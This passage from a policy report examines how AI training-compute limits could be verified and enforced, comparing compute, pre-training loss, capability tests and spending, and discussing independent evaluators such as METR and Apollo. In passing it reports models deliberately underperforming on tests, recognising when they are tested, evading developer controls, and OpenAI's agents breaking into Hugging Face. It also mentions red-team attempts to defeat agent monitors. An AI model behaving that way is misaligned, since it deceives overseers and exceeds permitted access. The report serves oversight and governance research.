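Reviewers then have to determine whether the count was right. If a better measurement gives a lower total, the developer can resume training until it reaches the new stopping point. If the count was right, the run is over. If the true total is above the limit, the model is forbidden, and the law needs to specify in advance whether the developer must delete it.

OpenAI's experience suggests that restarting takes much longer than stopping. In August, OpenAI said that a significant number of jobs remained paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI also relied on its own reviewers. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an internal advisory group that may review decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees them. A developer challenging a regulator's count would need a quick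 review by someone independent of both sides, since each day of waiting wastes another 2.4 million chip-hours. The law or the contract would also have to specify who pays for a wrong stop.

### Who may order a stop

None of the European or American laws described so far lets a regulator halt a run because of its compute total, but the US government has shown that it can act fast to restrict access to models that are already trained. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models on 12 June. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

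Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since moved towards supporting a government power to block training. In June, he called for the government to have legal authority to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory tests, as Turan (2026) reports in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation. The second would also let the government block internal training that posed an unacceptable risk, subject to a defined administrative process, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an article otherwise hostile to the plan. The fifth would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic,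 vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

These triggers depend on what a model can do and how well its developer protects it, so a FLOP count could not set them off. The regulator could use the count to decide when to test, for example after every 10^25 operations, and a halt mechanism built for a compute limit would work just as well after a failed test. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei also proposes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use a powerful new model to help develop its successor. Records of chip use could help show when the next large run began, but it would be much harder to show that nobody had used the new model to plan it.

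Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory testing but doubts that tests and audits would have any force. That doubt is reasonable, because the bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress allowed training to be blocked only under narrow conditions.

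Politico reported on that bill in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia for an order blocking the model. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

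A compute figure alone could not meet this test. A verifier might prove that a run had passed 10^26 FLOP, but the judge would need evidence of an imminent catastrophe, which is hard to produce for a half-trained model that nobody has used. The reporting deadline is also too slow to stop a run at the limit. Evaluators would have up to 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk, and in that time the example cluster would perform another 10^25 operations, a tenth of the limit. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, but deployment also comes after training.

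Requiring court approval protects developers from a government that wants to punish a company or favour its rival. But if a court took 14 days to rule, the example cluster would perform 4.8 × 10^25 operations in that time. Even if its estimate had an error of only 10%, the regulator would have to apply to the court on day 12, when the estimate was about 4.3 × 10^25. At that point the developer would have broken no law and could promise to stop before the limit.

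Settling the terms of a stop before the run begins would work better. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare preventive enforcement to payroll tax, which employers withhold before workers receive their wages, and later enforcement to the collection of back taxes. A law with a hard limit could make an automatic stop a condition of permission to train. The developer would accept the counting rule, the error margin and the stopping point in advance, and the run would stop without a new order when the verifier's count reached that point. The developer could then go to court to restart it. Officials would have less room for abuse than under a test of "unacceptable risk" if the regulator published the rule and the margin beforehand and could not change them for one company during a run.

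## What a verified compute figure says about a model

Even a perfectly measured and enforced limit of 10^26 FLOP would achieve little if the most capable models were trained with less compute than that. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were below 10^26 FLOP. How useful a verified compute figure is therefore depends on how closely training compute still tracks what a model can do.

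### Compute as a first filter

The case for compute rests on scaling laws. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's prediction error falls by about 11% for each tenfold increase in training compute. A model that predicts text better is usually better at other tasks too. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) concludes that compute works well as an initial filter. The regulator examines models with high figures and uses the results to decide what the developer has to do. The JRC study by Erben and colleagues also treats thresholds as rough.

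A filter can flag a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. If it flags a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing, and under EU law can argue that the model presents no systemic risk. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because that model never gets the examination that was supposed to correct the filter's mistakes. Calling compute "only a first filter" is therefore a poor response to complaints about misses, though it is a good one to complaints about false alarms.

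In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) expects compute thresholds to miss many risky models. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small new models often outperform much larger old ones, and better data, further training and extra computation during use can all make a model more capable while adding little training FLOP. She recommends adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using an index that combines compute with other measures.

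Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the developers with the most chips also benefit from better methods, so the largest runs at any date should still produce the strongest models, and new dangers should appear in those models first. This was reasonable in 2024, but it assumes that the leading developers put most of their extra compute into larger runs.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan (2026) made the disclosure on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that some of the models below 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, gave the same figure that day. He also clarified that the figure included reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

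With a threshold of 10^26, the American state laws would not require a transparency report for most of these models, however capable they were. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute. The threshold may therefore cover the strongest models but not slightly weaker ones.

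The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and nothing in the disclosure suggests that any leading Claude model fell below it. Anthropic also did not publish a rule for counting compute. The invented developer's largest total was 1.8 times its smallest. At that ratio, a model that Anthropic put at 6 × 10^25 could come to 1.1 × 10^26 under a broader rule.

IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that McCandlish also said relying on 10^26 alone could miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic had supported 10^26 in California as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes that it trains more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credence because it is asking for a rule that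 would cover more of its own models, though outsiders can't tell how many more without a compute figure for each model.

The disclosure also shows how little outsiders could infer. Nesov had guessed, partly from prices and profit margins, that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4.x models with 3 × 10^26 operations on 8-bit numbers. After the disclosure, he suggested that Anthropic had probably used 16-bit numbers, a smaller model and less data for each weight. A verifier with access to Anthropic's records could have determined all of these details.

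### Better algorithms

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, although he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls quickly:

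| Years from now | FLOP needed for a capability that takes 10^26 today |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The compute needed for a given capability would fall from the American threshold to the European one in about 15 months. This rate is an average and may not hold for every capability. McCandlish expects the decline to speed up as AI systems take over more algorithmic research.

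This is a problem for any treaty that depends on finding hidden clusters. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, needs ten months for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A year later, the same site could produce an equally capable model in about seven weeks. backslashN worries in particular about Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic advances public because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

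Nesov replied that a compute limit's usefulness depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. If Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. Those inputs are guesses, but the point is sound. Algorithmic progress shortens the time a given limit works, but the limit remains useful until developers can reach the dangerous capabilities with less compute than it allows.

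### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an index that combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that scores on this index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning.

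In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* cited reports that leading companies were struggling to improve their models with larger pre-training runs, partly because they lacked good data, while capabilities kept rising. As a result, a newer model could need less training compute than an older one. OpenAI used less to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse this (*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*).

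The legal totals include reinforcement learning, so a verifier would count it. But the rules count every operation equally, and developers found that, for a time, an extra operation spent on reinforcement learning improved a model more than one spent on pre-training. Two models with the same verified total can therefore differ widely in capability. An itemised account would at least show how the developer divided the compute.

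A training compute total excludes the computation a model does when somebody uses it, unless the output becomes training data. A model with 100 billion active weights performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it generates, so a 500-token answer takes about 10^14 FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 10^16 FLOP, and the model may solve problems that it could not solve with the short answer alone. The weights and the verified training total are the same in both cases. A regulator that cared about the difference would have to test the model with the largest reasoning budget that users can buy, and test it again if the developer raised that budget.

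### Pre-training loss

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pre-training loss. This number measures how badly a model predicts text after pre-training and before reinforcement learning. For each token in a test text, the evaluator takes the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and then averages the negative logarithms:

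loss = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(correct token)

Here n is the number of tokens, and a lower figure is better. OpenAI's figure for GPT-3.5 is about 0.99, which corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of 37%. The model that began producing major results in mathematics was at about 0.76, or 47%. Pachocki expects further new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not to cross it until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he named no first limit or date.

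Loss has one clear advantage over compute in that it accounts for better pre-training algorithms. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with a sixth of the operations, the model's FLOP total falls but its loss stays the same. A METR staff member quoted by thezvi preferred loss for this reason.

Its main weakness is that it does not register reinforcement learning at all. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the capability index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and IT之家 report the figures:

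| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140. Pachocki had listed this problem himself, but he thinks surprising new abilities come from pre-training and later training draws them out. OpenAI's more recent models give that view some support. thezvi reads OpenAI's curve as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then a large improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. But he doubts that the lower loss necessarily caused the jump in mathematics, since everything else was improving at the same time.

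Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss would lead developers to use smaller pre-trained models and more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. IT之家 reports that larger models behaved slightly better in Anthropic's automated tests, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so the trend is weak evidence.

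### Checking a loss figure

A verifier could measure a model's loss far more easily than its training compute. Running a model with 400 billion active weights over 10 million tokens takes 8 × 10^18 FLOP, which eight H100s could do in under an hour at 40% utilisation. The developer might not even have to show the weights. A proof of a model's score on a test text, like Liang and colleagues' *zkLLMPoT*, could be used to check a loss limit, though not a compute total.

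Comparing developers is harder. They use different test texts, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which other companies cannot normally use. They also use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose one developer's tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.80 per token, while another's splits the same text into 200 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.95. The second model predicted the text better despite its higher loss per token, because its total loss is 190 against 200. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, quoted by thezvi, suggested reporting bits per byte, which converts the total loss to bits and divides it by the length of the text in bytes. This gives 0.27 for the second model and 0.29 for the first. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft had measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text and got a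 loss of 0.819. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so their numbers are comparable.

Deliberate underperformance is the more serious problem, because a developer under a limit wants its model's loss to look high. Kaplan argues that the developer could change its training to worsen the score at almost no cost, without weakening the finished model. For example, if the test text were code, the developer could presumably leave much of the code out of pre-training and add it later. A verifier would then have to examine the training data and decide where pre-training ended, and would face most of the difficulties of checking a compute declaration.

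### Capability tests and spending

Capability tests are the most direct measure of what regulators care about, and an outsider with access to the model can run them without trusting the developer's records. Kaplan would use a general capability score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants auditors inside the laboratories, because outsiders have no access to unreleased models.

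Tests come late, however, because they need a model that already exists. They also become less useful as models improve. Pachocki notes that the benchmarks of GPT-3's time had little left to measure by GPT-4, and that most modern ones would make no sense for GPT-2. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evaluator METR is itself struggling to keep up. The length of software task that models complete half the time has reached up to 27 hours of skilled human work and is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would pass 100 hours in about seven months, and each new test would take longer to write and to calibrate against people. A poor result is also ambiguous, because the tester may have used the model badly or the model may have deliberately underperformed.

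Spending is easier to audit than any of these, and a developer has to budget for a run before starting it. Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog a statement from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10^26 FLOP model. These claims are consistent, since at $3 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million buys about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while 10^26 would cost about $210 million.

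Money would be a poor replacement for compute because that conversion depends on the price of chips, and a developer that owns its machines can choose how to spread their cost between projects. Better algorithms also reduce the cost of a given capability, just as they reduce the FLOP it requires. But spending includes purchased data and human labour, which a FLOP count omits, so it could supplement a compute threshold, as Casper and colleagues propose.

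| Measure | Known before training? | What a verifier needs | Easiest way to cheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Yes, approximately | Chip records and a list of the developer's chips | Leave out a run |
| Pre-training loss | Only as a forecast | The pre-trained model and a shared test text | Worsen the score on purpose |
| Capability tests | No | The finished model and tests it has not seen | Make the model underperform |
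| Spending | Yes, approximately | Accounts that separate one model from another | Charge the cost to another project |

### Raising or lowering the threshold

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary in light of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The growing number of models above 10^25 FLOP is a reason to raise the threshold, but algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it has fallen about 65-fold since the Act entered into force in August 2024. To cover the capabilities that took 10^25 FLOP then, the threshold would now have to be about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

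Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the danger it addresses. If the concern is a specific ability, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as models need less compute to gain that ability. If the concern is the unknown abilities of the most advanced models, the threshold should follow the frontier, which until recently meant raising it, so a single threshold cannot address both concerns. As Hooker suggests, a threshold that follows the frontier might cover a fixed percentage of the models released each year, but regulators would then need reliable compute totals for all of them, including those below the threshold.

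Anthropic proposes lowering the American threshold to 10^25, while a campaign in Europe seeks to raise the EU's threshold from that same figure. The two positions are partly compatible, because Anthropic's proposal covers only large developers, whereas the EU's threshold applies to companies of any size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other criteria, such as its benchmark results or number of users. A sensible compromise would be to require developers to file a compute figure and run basic tests at 10^25, and to use the test results to decide which models face the full duties. Small developers would have less to do, and the Commission would still learn about efficient models.

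### What a change of measure would do to a metering service

If more laws adopted a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a compute verification company would have many more runs to check. The added runs would be smaller and easier to hide among a large developer's other work. Clients far above the threshold would hardly need a precise count, so most of the demand for accurate measurement would come from developers just below it.

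If legal thresholds were based on pre-training loss or capability tests instead of compute, meters would lose much of their central role, because power sensors cannot measure how well a model predicts text. A metering company could still schedule the tests during a run and use hashes to confirm that the tested model was the one the developer had trained. Its evidence about undeclared runs would also remain useful, because nobody can test a model without knowing that it exists.

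Broader regulation could increase demand for verification again. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes state recommendations from November 2026 that would require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input. A model's FLOP total could not show whether a developer had obeyed such a cap, but records of which systems started which jobs might.

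*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting the total compute a company uses to improve AI capabilities. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that still works when companies relabel their projects. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. A verifier would have to classify the purpose of every large job, which is harder than counting its operations, but small gaps in the records would matter less than they do under a limit on single runs. If a developer with 200,000 H100s left 2% of a quarter's chip-hours out of its records, the gap could hide an entire run of 10^25 FLOP, but the company-wide total would be only 2% too low.

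## Who would sell the service, who would pay and who would trust it

No law requires a developer to buy an independent count of its training compute. Some customers already pay for related work, such as safety reviews and checks of chip locations. A compute verifier would have to start with those customers or wait for a new law.

### Where demand could come from

Illinois law comes closest to creating a market for compute verification. The yearly audits it requires from 2028 do not have to cover the FLOP total, but they will give auditors regular access to developers' records and staff. The legislature could fairly easily add a compute count to them. But the count would miss the developers that most need checking, because a company that says its largest model used just under 10^26 FLOP does not have to be audited.

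The European Commission could create demand sooner. The AI Act lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so it could pay a verifier to do this work. The Commission's first formal requests for information did not cover compute totals. If later ones did, a developer reporting a total just below 10^25 FLOP would have good reason to buy a more precise, verified figure.

Cloud providers have little reason today to pay someone to count their customers' training compute. They know what their customers rented, and the US executive order that would have made them report large clusters is no longer in force. They would have more reason under a hard limit on training compute, because a provider with the authority to suspend a customer's machines would want a third party to have done the count.

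Export controls already create demand for checks on chips, because a company that sells restricted chips needs to know which country they are in and who uses them. These checks don't require counting operations. A verifier could sell location checks first and add compute counts later, since both can rely on signed statements from the chips.

Insurers are less likely customers. An insurer covering damage caused by a model would want to know what the model can do, who uses it and how well the developer protects it. It would learn little about these from a verified total of training compute, so the total would hardly affect the premium.

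Agreements between companies have produced contracts. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The contracts that followed cover safety but do not provide for counting compute.

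If AI companies agreed to limit their training runs, each would want evidence that the others were complying. Rivals would be unusually good customers because they would be paying to find violations. States would have the same motive, but only after signing a treaty.

### Possible suppliers

Two young firms are working on the methods, Lucid Computing on attestation and Amodo Design on re-running. Neither method is ready for a frontier run. Before relying on either, a regulator should ask for a blind trial in which outside engineers hide extra training in some jobs and the firm has to identify which ones.

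Cloud providers' ties to the largest developers make them more useful as a source of evidence for another verifier than as verifiers themselves.

Audit firms know how to sample records, manage conflicts of interest and carry liability, but they would have to hire people who understand chips. The consultancy Accenture has such people in Faculty, its AI business. Anthropic chose Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company. Faculty plans to evaluate models, test them adversarially and check whether they behave as intended, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

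Among the non-profit evaluators, METR has a long public record. Its site lists, among other work, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025 and three-week attempts to defeat the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. It has also published unwelcome findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

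METR takes no payment for this work. It is funded by donations, and its fundraising page, *METR*, says it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR discloses that it does accept free access to models and free tokens (credit for using them). These are worth money, and a company could withdraw them after an unfavorable report.

Even METR has too few people for the amount of material it has to review. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated on site for six days in total. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A compute verifier would have less trouble because ordinary software can add up chip-hours, but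 it would still need people to work out what each large job was for.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The nearest precedent for a compute check is METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR published its report on 5 November.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it could see. The list includes measures of training compute in many areas of the company's work, the efficiency of algorithms and of chip use, test scores for unreleased models, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, though some sensitive topics were out of bounds. Two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting data for METR and discussing the analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld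 information that it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. A compute verifier's public statement could be much like this finding, which answers a question that matters to outsiders without revealing how much compute any model used.

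METR was free to choose its conclusions, and some were unflattering to Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic heavily redacted the evidence. The company could remove anything non-public from the full report of about 100 pages, and METR could only say what access it had been given, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on them.

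Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping other developers go faster would also have increased the risks METR was worried about. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

This would be less of a problem for a compute total. Infobae reports that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret the evidence on acceleration, but a compute total is mostly arithmetic once someone has fixed the counting rule, so a second verifier with the same access should get nearly the same answer. A regulator could also read the unredacted version. thezvi accepted the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but wants Congress to subpoena METR's unredacted report.

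Heavy redaction is not inevitable, either. METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But a compute verifier should expect terms closer to those of the later study, because Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as its example of commercially sensitive material.

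The study has a more basic limitation as a test of verification. METR took part by invitation and analysed data that Anthropic had collected and chosen to share. This is a good way to learn what a cooperative company's figures mean, but a company that wanted to hide a training run could have left it out of the data.

### The terms for embedded assessors

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a separate, longer-term arrangement with METR. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can object to these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

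METR is the only evaluator on these terms. NDTV describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports from firms it has not worked with before, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. A developer could therefore probably suppress an unwelcome total from a new compute verifier at first, which would make the verifier's favourable totals worth little to anyone else.

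Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share it after an internal review when there is a strong reason. Without the architecture, a compute verifier could not apply the model formula and would have to rely on the hardware method.

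OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR and the research organisations Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for assessments of alignment and safeguards. METR will look at OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Counting the operations in that run would add modestly to METR's work.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

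In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access", and critics say these terms fall well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

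Restricting outside reviewers to contacts the developer has approved may be tolerable in a study of model behaviour. In a compute check, it would defeat one of the few methods that work against undeclared runs, which is hearing from employees who know about them. A dishonest developer would be very unlikely to approve those employees, and few of them would report a hidden run if the company had to be told first.

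### Who appoints and pays in other industries

In financial auditing and in the EU's emissions trading system, the company being checked pays for the check. The two systems protect the result in different ways.

| | US financial audit | EU emissions reporting | METR at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the checker? | Independent directors | The company | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The company | The company | METR's donors |
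| Who accredits the checker? | A public oversight board | A national accreditation body | Nobody |
| Who can punish a bad check? | The board, the SEC and the courts | The accreditation body | No specialised body |

The American rules come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from other services to Enron than from the audit. The act put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. It also barred auditors from selling bookkeeping and several other services to companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of the audit to change every five years. The act created an oversight board that inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them.

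Anthropic has part of a similar arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewer, according to Signal and Syntax's *AI Safety Verified*. If the trust could also set the reviewer's fee and protect the reviewer from dismissal, it would do much of what an audit committee does.

Emissions reporting is the closer comparison, because the verifier checks a physical quantity that the company has calculated. A factory or power plant calculates its yearly emissions using a monitoring plan approved by its national authority, then hires a verifier. EU Regulation 2018/2067 requires the verifier to be independent of the company and to hold accreditation, which the accreditation body can suspend or withdraw. A company that does not hand in enough emission allowances must pay €100, adjusted for inflation, for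 each tonne not covered, and still owes the allowances.

Two details would transfer well to compute. If a company fails to file a satisfactory report, the authority makes its own conservative estimate, so the company doesn't benefit from missing records. Assuming peak speed whenever a meter fails would have the same effect for compute. The rules also set a threshold for material errors, generally 5% of reported emissions, but 2% at sites emitting more than 500,000 tonnes a year. The Commission's 30% for compute is far looser. Emissions verifiers can be stricter partly because much of the total comes from fuel, which suppliers measure and invoice. For compute, similar outside records exist for chip-hours but not for utilisation.

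A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it is unsafe to let a company choose and pay its checker, and neither system shows otherwise. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that auditors hired this way tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher.

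For about half of the 473 factories in the study, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also rewarded accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things together, the results don't show how much of the effect came from the central fund. But a compute verifier would face the same temptation to report falsely that a client complied, since its most anxious clients would be those with totals just above a threshold.

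Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluation, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better.

### Whether a verifier could cover its costs

Suppose a verifier employs 30 people at $400,000 each, including overheads, and spends another $3 million a year on secure premises and equipment. Its fixed costs are $15 million. At the earlier price of $210 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a run of 10^25 costs about $21 million. If each client does one such run a year, its share of the fixed costs is:

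| Clients | Share of fixed costs | As part of a 10^26 run | As part of a 10^25 run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $15 million | 7% | 71% |
| 3 | $5 million | 2.4% | 24% |
| 10 | $1.5 million | 0.7% | 7% |
| 30 | $0.5 million | 0.2% | 2.4% |

Re-running 2% of a training run would add about 2% to its cost. With ten clients at the American threshold, verification would add less than 3% in total. With three clients at the European threshold, it would add about a quarter, and smaller developers would reasonably object. The staff costs behind these estimates are invented, but the pattern would be similar with other figures.

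The number of clients a verifier can serve depends partly on secrecy. The Indian Express reports that the negotiators discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Under that rule, a compute verifier would need a separate team for every client and would save little by having several. A cheaper solution is to limit which staff inside the firm can see a client's information. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. METR also sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename (METR, 2026).

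A firm with records from several developers would also attract thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed that earlier that year attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A compute verifier could reduce the risk by leaving most records on the developer's premises and taking away only totals and hashes.

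Private investors may hesitate, because the market could disappear if lawmakers replaced compute with another measure. Donors may be more patient. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, enough to cover the hypothetical verifier's fixed costs for nearly five years. Export-control work could bring in some revenue in the meantime.

### Liability for mistakes

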